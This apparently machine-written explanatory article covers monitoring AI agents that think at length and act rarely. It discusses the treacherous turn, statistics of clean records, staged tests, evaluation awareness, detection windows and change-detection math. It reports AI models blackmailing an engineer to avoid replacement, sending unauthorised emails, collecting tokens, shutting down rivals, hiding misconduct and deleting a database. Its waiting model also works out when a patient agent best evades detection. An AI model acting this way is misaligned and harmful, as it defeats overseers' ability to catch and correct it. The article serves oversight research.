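# Monitoring AI agents that act rarely but decisively after long hidden preparation

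## Agents that think for long and act seldom

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by reasoning and using tools. People use agents to write software, answer customer requests and trade cryptocurrency. They usually oversee an agent by watching what it does and stepping in when something looks wrong. This suits agents that act often and in small steps, because mistakes show early and are easy to correct. But a capable agent may do nearly all of its work in thought and act on the world only a few times, each time with a decisive action, which is a well-prepared action whose effects are large and hard or impossible to reverse. Preparation is everything the agent does beforehand towards a decisive action, in thought or in the world.

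### How an agent works

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings used the word "agent" for a system that perceives an environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, keeps that idea and centres it on a loop in which the system observes, updates its stored state, reasons, acts and adjusts to the result. This excludes single chatbot answers and fixed scripts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent more simply as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

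Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model acts through a harness, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that provides the control loop and executes the tools. When the model writes a tool call, a short formatted request to run a command or open a file, the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) credits this pattern to ReAct, a 2022 method that alternates stretches of reasoning with actions and the resulting observations.

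A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers or acts. This text is called its chain of thought. In an agent, it also appears between tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude can evaluate each tool result before deciding what to do next. A model may write two lines before calling a tool, or it may write hundreds of pages. Long tasks can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and agents then summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. An overseer might therefore want to see more than the chain of thought. A planning trace is any record of an agent's preparation that an overseer can examine, including its chain of thought, notes, messages and test runs.

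### What a monitor can observe

A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent and raises alerts. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, lists four things a monitor can examine: the agent's external actions, its reasoning text (the chain of thought), its internal activations and the messages that agents send one another.

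Actions are the most basic evidence. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, describes monitoring actions alone as baseline protection on tasks where the harmful act is obviously incriminating, but insufficient by itself. An agent that seldom acts also leaves very little of this evidence to examine.

Taylor considers the chain of thought the most informative signal at present. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why it can contain things that an agent's answers leave out. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding the final result without grading the reasoning directly, so a model may learn to keep an intent to misbehave out of its answers but not out of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also warn that the chain of thought is an incomplete account of the computation behind it.

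A probe is a small classifier that searches a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for a pattern such as deception. It works without readable text. Developers have begun to use simple probes in their products, but Taylor considers the more ambitious methods of this kind too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

The monitor is now often another AI. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls it typical to have one frontier agent check another by reviewing its actions and the text it uses to plan them. How well this can work depends partly on the monitorability of the agent under review. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it functions as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill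 and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the same institute, defines it more narrowly, as the extent to which overseers can catch an agent when it does something undesirable. The narrower definition fits decisive actions better, since a general understanding of an agent is of little use if its one harmful act goes undetected. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes in its chain of thought that it means to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats and leaves this out.

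### Why a sensible agent may wait

Driving NASA's Perseverance rover is a harmless example of long preparation and rare action. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live. Engineers plan a route, send it, and learn the outcome afterwards. On 8 and 10 December 2025 the rover drove two routes that Claude had planned for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission.

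Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude then analysed overhead images, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and criticised and revised its own waypoints. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). This work led to two drives, of 210 and 246 metres. The engineers had reason to be cautious, because an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

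The same considerations apply beyond Mars. Thinking takes an AI little time and few resources, whereas a laboratory culture or a construction project takes days or years to show whether a decision was right. An agent can discard any number of bad ideas before it acts, but some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, cannot be undone.

A toy calculation shows how much longer it is worth checking a plan when failure is irreversible. Suppose an agent's first plan has a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault, each hour of checking halves that chance, and an hour of checking costs $10. If a failure costs $100 to put right, the expected loss is $10 and an hour of checking would save only $5 of it, so the agent does best to act at once and learn from what happens. If a failure costs a million dollars that nobody can recover, the expected loss starts at $100,000, and each of the first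 thirteen hours of checking saves more than it costs. At ten million dollars, each of the first sixteen hours does. The calculation is the same whether the plan serves the agent's users or works against them.

The assumption that every hour halves the risk is generous, because thinking cannsupply a fact the agent has never observed. For example, Claude had not seen the rover's ground-level pictures, which showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the engineers divided the route more finely there than Claude had. An agent with only one try therefore has reason to gather information and run tests as well as think, and others can observe some of that preparation.

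An agent has a further reason to wait if its overseers would reject its aims. Discovery could end its chances, so it may get only one attempt even if the act itself is reversible. This reasoning underlies the idea of a treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI cooperates until it expects to succeed, then openly pursues its own aims. But a careful and honest agent would also think for a long time and act rarely, so this pattern alone is weak evidence about an agent's aims.

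Agents that think for long and act seldom were rare in the usage that Anthropic studied around the turn of 2026. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. Its longest stretches of work were growing, though, with the 99.9th percentile rising from just under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's customers, Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible. These included actions such as emailing a customer, so the share of decisive actions was probably far smaller. Anthropic could examine each call only in isolation, without the steps that led to it, and those steps are most of what an overseer would need to assess a rare, well-prepared action.

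Agents have since taken on longer work, and Taylor and colleagues describe them as carrying out long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that benchmarks of task length usually measure how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can safely be left unattended.

Human approval of each action is easier when an agent acts rarely. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. An agent that acts only twice a day can stop for approval each time. However, the approver must still judge whether the action is sound, and the information needed to do so is in the agent's preparation.

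### A day of reasoning in numbers

That material can run to millions of words a day. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 8.64 million tokens in a day, or about 6.5 million words by the common rule of thumb that four tokens make about three English words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 430 hours to read them, which is almost eleven weeks of full-time work. Keeping pace with this one agent would take eighteen people reading around the clock.

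The speed of 100 tokens a second is a round number chosen for the example. An agent that spends part of the day waiting for its tools will write less, and one running ten copies of itself may write ten times as much. The reading speed of 250 words a minute is probably too high, since it suits ordinary prose and a chain of thought may be full of code, abandoned attempts and half-finished arithmetic.

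Automated monitors can keep up because a language model reads text much faster than it writes it. But they use computing power, which developers ration. OpenAI's monitoring scheme of October 2026 begins with probes on internal activity that need little computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Only a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as harmless gets further review. Activity from OpenAI's internal coding agents and from training runs of its most advanced models skips the probes and goes straight to an AI reviewer.

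A business that builds its agent on another company's model may see less of the model's reasoning than the developer does. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers never receive the raw chain of thought. They get a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field.

### Long, hidden and unread

Preparation can be long, unread, or deliberately hidden by the agent. People easily confuse these properties, and an overseer who does so is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

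An agent can prepare for a long time without being dangerous. Claude's preparation for the rover drives was long by the standards of a single prompt, but the engineers set up the process, tested the resulting commands and corrected the route. A monitor that flagged all long thinking would flag careful agents along with dangerous ones. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, would rise as agents took on harder tasks.

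Preparation may go unread even though the text exists and a competent reader could follow it. The overseer may have had too much to read, sampled other parts of the text, or had access only to a summary. More reading can close this gap. If someone has kept the text, investigators can also read it after an incident, but that may be too late to prevent the damage from an irreversible action.

An agent may hide its preparation by leaving its real plan out of the chain of thought or by wording the plan so that it looks innocent. Korbak and colleagues consider it possible that even on a hard task the chain of thought would contain only benign-looking reasoning, while the incriminating reasoning stayed elsewhere. A monitor that read every word could still miss such a plan, and the overseer would have to rely on other evidence, such as the agent's internal activity or its actions. A plan does not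 have to be long to be hidden, and one of two sentences may be easier to conceal than one of two million words.

An agent's reasoning can also be unreadable when the agent isn't trying to hide it. Some experimental models can reason in their internal state without having to put their thoughts into words, and a model's written reasoning may drift away from ordinary English during training. An overseer who finds no readable plan therefore cannot conclude that the agent hid one.

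These differences matter more as evidence becomes scarcer. In pre-release tests of frontier models, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. An honest agent working on a hard problem, an agent whose plan nobody has read, and an agent that conceals its plan may all look the same from the outside, with a long period of little visible activity followed by an action. Which of them can overseers still tell apart within the detection window, the time between the first observable sign of a plan and the last moment when anyone can prevent its harm?

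## The treacherous turn and the limits of a clean record

An agent's clean record can fail to show whether it is honest or concealing a plan. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave the treacherous turn its name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this can happen when an AI has reason to behave well for as long as people can stop it. An agent that has finished thousands of tasks without doing harm may therefore be no safer than one that has finished ten.

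### Bostrom's argument

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) set out the argument in stages in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, starting with an AI whose aims resemble the ones people want it to have but differ in some important respect. While the AI has little intelligence, the difference does not matter, because it can only do simple tasks that people want done anyway. At an intermediate level, it realises that its aims differ, that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on them, and that it can pretend to share people's aims. At a high level, it takes control so that nobody can correct it, and then acts on the aims it had concealed.

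In Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn, the AI grows more cooperative as it gets smarter, then strikes "without warning or provocation". A developer who counted incidents would therefore see fewer and fewer until the AI struck.

The treacherous turn argument requires an agent that has lasting aims, knows that people oversee it, is patient, and can judge when it can win. An agent that lacks one of these could still do harm, but it would have no reason to wait for the right moment, or no way to recognise it.

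Giving something up now for a later gain makes sense only if the agent will still want that gain later. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a clever AI need not have good aims. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* adds that an agent has reason to keep its present goals from changing, because its future self is then more likely to achieve them. In a review also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) suspects Bostrom of projecting human traits onto machines. He argues that AI systems willing to build successors quite unlike themselves might outcompete systems that guard their identity and goals.

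Many current agents may fail this condition simply because they start each task with no memory of the last one. A plan could then outlast a single task only if each new copy of the agent arrived at it independently, or if earlier copies left notes, which overseers can look for.

The agent must also know that people watch it and would object to its aims, since otherwise it has no motive to hide them. It must be patient enough to prefer a good chance of success later to a poor chance now. It must also judge when it can win, which is probably the hardest condition to meet, because it gets caught if it acts too early and its developer may replace it if it waits too long.

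Anthropic has tried to measure something close to this ability in Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes a test of whether the model could take harmful one-off actions at the strategically best frequency. Anthropic had little confidence in the result because it had not drawn out the model's full ability. thezvi would proceed as if future models had the skill, since a model that wanted to subvert oversight would have an incentive to fail the test.

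A system does not need much intelligence to behave differently after a test. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) describes digital organisms, small self-copying programs that evolve inside a computer. When an experimenter tested how fast they replicated, the organisms evolved to "play dead" during the test and to speed up once it was over. They did this without planning or any awareness of being watched, because selection favoured programs that copied themselves slowly under test and quickly elsewhere. Training could favour the same pattern in an AI model if the model can detect a difference between its tests and ordinary use.

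Others have tried to reproduce the treacherous turn in toy models. The *Treacherous Turn* entry on the discussion forum LessWrong lists a toy model by Stuart Armstrong and Michaël Trazzi's gridworld, a small board on which a program can move and learn. Such models can show that the argument is coherent, but they provide little evidence of how often trained models meet its conditions, because the person who builds the toy model also supplies the motive and the opportunity.

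### Would a weaker system give itself away?

Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. His main argument, in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is that human values are so complicated that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn them than to fake them. A liar must keep each new lie consistent with all the earlier ones, which quickly becomes difficult.

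Baum and colleagues call this view the "sordid stumble". It holds that an AI without desirable values will reveal this by behaving badly before it learns that people object and how to deceive them. Overseers would therefore get a warning while they are still in control and can retrain the system or shut it down.

There is some evidence for this. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* describes a staged scenario in which an engineer was about to replace Claude Opus 4, and fictional emails revealed that the engineer was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. This is a crude move for an agent with hidden aims, and it made the problem obvious to the developer. Claude Opus 4.6 later sent some emails without permission and aggressively collected login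 tokens during internal use. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, may also have been an early blunder.

These cases show that some bad tendencies reveal themselves early, but they cannot show that all do, because an overseer learns only of the systems that stumbled. The reply also depends on what people do after a stumble. If a developer trains the visible behaviour away, the next model's record will improve whether the model has better values or has only become better at hiding the old ones. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi reports that Claude Mythos took overeager or mistaken actions less often than any earlier model. Anthropic accepted that it could be both its most aligned model so far and the one whose failures would be the most dangerous.

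Goertzel's essay for IEET also assumes that people teach the system human values thoroughly, in real interactions, and that it has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as they ask. Present agents do not clearly meet these conditions, since an agent that can write millions of tokens a day has plenty of computing power to spare. The abstract of his paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* describes the thesis as far from definitively proven, though more solid than Bostrom's premises.

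A patient agent may have few lies to keep track of. If it does its work properly and plans a single betrayal, it has to hide only that intention, whereas an agent that sabotages its work every day has to explain away a growing number of odd results. Bostrom also considered an AI that has nothing to hide at first. As Goertzel recounts, such an AI might become clever enough to discover a harmful way of reaching its goals that it could not have thought of before. Until then it would have been cooperating sincerely, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing.

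Baum and colleagues add that the outcome depends on how hard people look for deception. A clumsy deceiver can succeed if nobody tries to catch it. On balance, the reply is a good reason to expect some warnings from AI systems in general, but it is less reassuring about an agent that seldom acts, because such an agent has fewer chances to stumble.

### How long a patient agent waits

A small model with invented numbers illustrates what a patient agent gains by waiting and how monitoring affects that gain.

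Suppose that an agent prepares for T days and then acts once. If nobody stops it first, its plan works with probability 1 − e^(−kT), where k is the speed at which preparation pays off. Preparation helps a great deal at the start and less and less after that. Meanwhile, overseers detect the agent at a rate of h per day, so it remains undetected for the whole period with probability e^(−hT). The chance that it both escapes detection and succeeds is

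P(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−kT)).

Waiting a little longer raises the plan's chance of working but also the risk of discovery. The agent does best to act when the proportional gain from more preparation, k / (e^(kT) − 1), has fallen to the detection rate h. Solving for T gives the best time to act:

T = (1/k) ln(1 + k/h).

The table uses k = 0.1 a day, which means that a week of preparation gives about an even chance of success.

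| Detection rate per day (h) | Best preparation time | Detected while preparing | Acts and fails | Acts and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46 days | 5% | 1% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 24 days | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 7 days | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 day | 61% | 35% | 4% |

Raising the detection rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the agent's preparation from about 24 days to 7 and its overall success rate from about 72% to 25%. Success falls partly because more agents are caught during preparation, and partly because agents rush, so more of them act on plans that do not work. An overseer who improves the monitoring may therefore see more failed attempts even though the agents have not become worse. In this model, a failed attempt can come from a calculating agent that acted early because waiting risked detection.

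The agent's success depends only on the ratio of k to h. If monitoring becomes ten times as effective and agents prepare ten times as fast, the overseer is back at 72%, and the agent needs 2.4 days instead of 24.

Uncertainty about the monitoring lowers the agent's chance of success. Suppose it believes the detection rate is 0.01 when the true rate is 0.1. It will wait 24 days, and overseers will catch it about nine times in ten. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will act after a week with a half-ready plan and succeed 47% of the time, instead of the 72% it could have achieved with a correct estimate. This is a reason to keep some details of a monitoring scheme secret.

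Monitoring can also deter an agent from acting. If the agent would lose everything by failing, a 25% chance of success justifies acting only when the agent values success more than four times as much as what it gets by continuing to cooperate. An agent deterred in this way does no harm for the moment, but its aims have not changed, and its record is as clean as an honest agent's.

The model's weakest assumption is that the detection rate is constant. An agent that prepares by thinking in text that nobody reads may face a rate close to zero and could wait for months, while one that must gather information or run tests risks detection each time it does so. The model also assumes that detection stops the agent at once, but any delay in the response helps the agent.

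### What 3,000 clean actions prove

An overseer who cannot see the preparation has to rely on the record of actions. If each action independently has the same probability p of a harmful failure, the chance that an agent acts n times without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

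After 20 clean actions, the bound is about 14%, so a record of that length is compatible with a rate of about one serious failure in seven actions. After 3,000 clean actions, the bound is 0.1%. For large n, it is close to 3/n.

An agent that acts twice a day takes ten days to complete 20 actions and more than four years to complete 3,000. By then its developer will probably have replaced the underlying model several times, so the early part of the record will come from what is in effect a different agent. Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high for decisive actions, because at two actions a day it means a roughly even chance of at least one failure within a year.

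*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small number of tests. A language model's output varies between attempts, so a prompt that almost always produces a refusal may occasionally produce dangerous instructions. The method estimates an elicitation probability for each test prompt, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If 10,000 prompts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

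Most of the danger usually comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a small test may miss the worst of them, so the researchers extrapolate. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and calculate the share of prompts that score above a given level. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line as the level rises, which extreme value theory (the statistics of very large values) predicts for many distributions. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the scale of real use.

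The forecasts worked fairly well. In experiments on chemical and biological misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a range of roles, such as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

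Repeated sampling is useful for monitoring an agent that acts rarely. The agent's live record holds one outcome for each decision, but an overseer who has saved the circumstances of a decision can rerun it a thousand times and see how often the agent gets it wrong. This would reveal a careless agent much sooner than waiting for a thousand new decisions.

The extrapolation assumes, however, that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only the case where the two sets differ in number. Their method extrapolates from a tendency that is already faintly visible in the tests, but an agent that times its betrayal may not show such a tendency. Its probability of misbehaving could be almost zero on every test prompt and almost one when a real opportunity arrives. The ten highest test scores would not show this, so the line fitted to them would not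 predict the change in the agent's behaviour.

The 95% bound has the same weakness, since it holds only if future actions resemble past ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this matters. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, 900 are honest, 50 are impulsive offenders and 50 are patient offenders. An impulsive offender does something harmful in 5% of its actions, whatever the circumstances. A patient offender does so only when it sees a real chance of success, which happens once in 10,000 actions.

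All 900 honest agents complete 100 actions without harm. An impulsive offender has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of doing the same, so probably none of the 50 remains. A patient offender has a 0.9999^100, or about 99%, chance, so 49 or 50 of them remain. Patient offenders now make up 5.2% of the remaining agents, up slightly from 5%, because the impulsive ones have dropped out. A clean record is thus strong evidence that an agent is not an impulsive offender, but almost no evidence that it is not a patient one.

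The proportions are invented, but the result does not depend on them. A patient offender and an honest agent behave alike until an opportunity comes, so their behavior before then cannot show which is which.

### Staged opportunities and the agents that notice them

The main remedy is to give an agent an apparent chance to do something harmful before a real one arises, while making sure that no harm can result. For example, overseers can give it access to a server that it could copy itself to. A patient offender may take the chance, whereas an honest agent would leave it alone, so the test can distinguish them. In 2015, Goertzel similarly proposed experiments on weaker AI systems to learn when treacherous turns occur.

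In the example above, suppose that the overseers stage ten opportunities and that a patient offender takes each one with 30% probability. It has about a 3% chance of resisting all ten. The tests would leave only one or two of the 49 or 50 patient offenders that 100 ordinary actions had failed to expose. Their share would fall from 5.2% to about 0.2%, a reduction that thousands of ordinary actions could not achieve.

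Developers already run such tests, including the blackmail scenario. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes another, in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent, and Anthropic also saw behaviour that hid the agent's misconduct from evaluation. In a third test, SHADE-Arena, evaluators give a model a harmful side task. According to thezvi, earlier Claude models that reasoned at length tended to give themselves away by mentioning the side task in their reasoning, and Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this. Goertzel's reply predicts early slips of this kind, but they may become rarer as models improve.

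The objection to staged opportunities is that an agent may recognise them as tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. An agent that notices a test is not necessarily dishonest, since it may act as it would have anyway. But if its good behaviour depends on believing it is being tested, the result reveals little about what it will do at other times. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had raised a similar concern about Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur.

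Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem than an ordinary weakness in a test because repeating the test does not fix it. Suppose that half of the patient offenders in the example can recognise every staged opportunity. After ten tests, about 25 offenders remain, making up just under 3% of the surviving agents. Another hundred tests of the same kind would lengthen the record but hardly change this figure, because the remaining offenders recognise such tests.

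Developers could make the tests more realistic, but that has drawbacks. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* in late 2026 that Anthropic had temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, following incidents of its own. A sealed environment is safer but easier to recognise as a test. The largest opportunities are also the hardest to stage. A developer can build a convincing fake server in an afternoon, but an agent that waits until it runs much of the developer's real infrastructure could check its situation against thousands of details that nobody could fake all at once.

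Staged opportunities can still deter an agent that cannot tell them from real ones. If nine out of ten apparent opportunities are tests, acting is worthwhile only if the agent would gain more than nine times as much from success as it would lose by getting caught. The deterrent works only while the tests remain convincing. Deterrence also makes the tests less informative about the agent's aims, because a deterred agent passes up every opportunity, just as a harmless one would.

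### Why METR judged the risk low

If a clean record cannot rule out an agent that is waiting to act, any claim that present models are safe has to rest partly on something else. In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic argues that its models probably do not have strong abilities that they can conceal, and that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without anyone having noticed. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models and its own alignment tests. Anthropic also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts. It assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. According to ITmedia, the report raised Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

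METR reviewed the argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims, and they found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking it.

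Limited capability is reassuring regardless of the agent's aims. In the waiting model, a plan that would fail even after long preparation is harmless however patient the agent is. But much of the evidence about capability also comes from tests, and an agent that wants to appear weak can fail them on purpose. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to do this without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. thezvi doubts that developers can count on future models to be this open.

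The reassurance also weakens as models improve. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined a different danger, AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

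## How the time for detection shrinks

Overseers who cannot rely on a clean record have to catch a harmful plan while the agent is still preparing it. The time they have to do this, the detection window, starts when the first sign of the plan appears in a log that a monitor could read, which may be long before anyone notices it. The window ends when nobody can prevent the harm anymore.

### Noticing, judging and stopping

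Overseers must notice the warning sign, judge whether it matters and stop the agent before it does irreversible damage. Suppose an agent starts testing stolen login details 72 hours before it can do such damage. A monitor reads the logs once a day, so it may take up to 24 hours to raise an alarm. An analyst needs another 6 hours to reach the alarm and decide it is serious, and an engineer needs 2 hours to revoke every login the agent holds. The overseers therefore need at most 32 hours, which leaves at least 40 to spare. If the agent starts testing the details only 20 hours before it acts, the same overseers may be up to 12 hours late.

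People who protect nuclear sites make the same comparison. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), training material from Sandia National Laboratories, calls it the principle of timely detection, which requires guards to respond in less time than the intruder still needs after the first detection. The critical detection point is the last sensor on the intruder's route that leaves the guards enough time. An alarm beyond that point may help identify a thief but cannot prevent the theft. When a monitor examines only an agent's final action, its alarm often comes too late in the same way, and making the monitor more accurate would not help unless the alarm also came earlier.

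Automation can speed up parts of incident response. *AIR* (2026) describes an incident-response system for AI agents and measures the system's time to confirm an incident separately from its time to contain the damage and recover. Confirmation took only a small fraction of the agents' running time.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. For an AI that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures that officials must authorise. Authorisation takes time, so the response to a treacherous turn may be slower than the response to an accident.

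### What shortens the window

The time for detection shrinks if the first sign of preparation comes later. An agent that works out its plan in thought, or rehearses it on a private copy of its target, may do nothing suspicious in the outside world until it is almost ready. Its preparation may take just as long, but overseers who watch only actions see just the end of it.

When an agent takes fewer visible steps, overseers may have just as much time to detect a problem but less evidence to work with. If the agent opens an account on Monday and misuses it on Friday, they have four days to respond but only one ambiguous event to judge.

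Faster execution leaves less time between the first sign of an attack and the point of no return. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered to others on the same network. The fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst who needs six hours to get to an alarm would be too late to stop the spread in either case.

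Sometimes the first harmful act completes the harm. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), a single request to the hosting company Railway erased both the database and the backups stored with it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. The agent had wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment, and it had no hidden plan.

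A monitor would have had a little time to catch the agent before its deletion request. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent had found a long-lived login token on disk, and a monitor could have flagged its use. Railway later recovered the data, which had seemed permanently lost. Its dashboard already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, and the company also extended this delay to the programming interface the agent had used. Someone would now have two days to notice the same mistake.

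Another solution is to block the action until it passes a check. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a fictional robot maker whose coding agent may be working against the company. One control suspends the agent and withdraws its code after an alarm. The safety case includes the objection that code caught only after it has entered the product stays there until overseers withdraw it. Another control therefore blocks any code that does not correspond to an approved requirement or change request.

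### How many observations an alarm needs

A monitor also needs enough evidence to justify an alarm. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to detect a change in a stream of data as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms. Engineers use it in quality control, for example to detect when a machine starts producing faulty parts.

The standard method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score. An observation raises the score if it is more likely after the change than before it, and lowers the score if the opposite is true. The score cannot fall below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. If p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the probabilities of observation x before and after the change, the score after observation t is

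S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]).

Suppose a monitor labels every action "odd" or "ordinary". Honest agents' actions look odd 10% of the time, and a plotting agent's look odd 50% of the time. An odd action adds ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6, to the score, and an ordinary one subtracts about 0.6. The score rises by about 0.5 per action on average if the agent is plotting and tends to fall if it is honest, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains for the general case.

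The average rise after the change is D, the information each observation carries about the change. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats, units based on the natural logarithm:

D = Σ p₁(x) ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)].

The other quantity that matters is γ, the mean number of observations between false alarms. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, found simple rules that are close to optimal when false alarms must be very rare. For large γ, the shortest expected delay that any method can guarantee in the worst case is about

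ln(γ)/D.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Lorden's work, describes the proof that CUSUM reaches this limit as the first optimality result for the problem. The formula takes this form because the monitor must collect about ln(γ) nats of evidence to keep false alarms γ observations apart, and each observation supplies D nats.

With γ = 1,000,000, the monitor needs about 13.8 nats of evidence. If each action supplies 0.5 nats, the monitor needs about 28 actions, which is too many if the agent takes only five. In the example, even five odd actions in a row would raise the score from zero to only 8.

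The overseers could accept more false alarms. Five actions supply about 2.5 nats on average, and an alarm threshold at that level would produce roughly one false alarm every 12 actions. A single agent that acts twice a day would then trigger one unnecessary review every six days, which may be acceptable. Keeping γ at a million would give that agent one false alarm in almost 1,400 years. But an overseer with 10,000 such agents would face about 1,700 false alarms a day at the looser setting and one every 50 days at the stricter one.

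A monitor that can read the agent's reasoning gets many more observations. Suppose a certain kind of phrase appears in 10% of an honest agent's reasoning steps and 14.5% of a plotting agent's. Each step provides only 0.01 nats of evidence, but about 1,400 steps are enough for an alarm at γ = 1,000,000. If a step is 100 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens a second, it writes 1,400 steps in about 23 minutes. A plan that takes a day of reasoning contains more than 86,000 steps.

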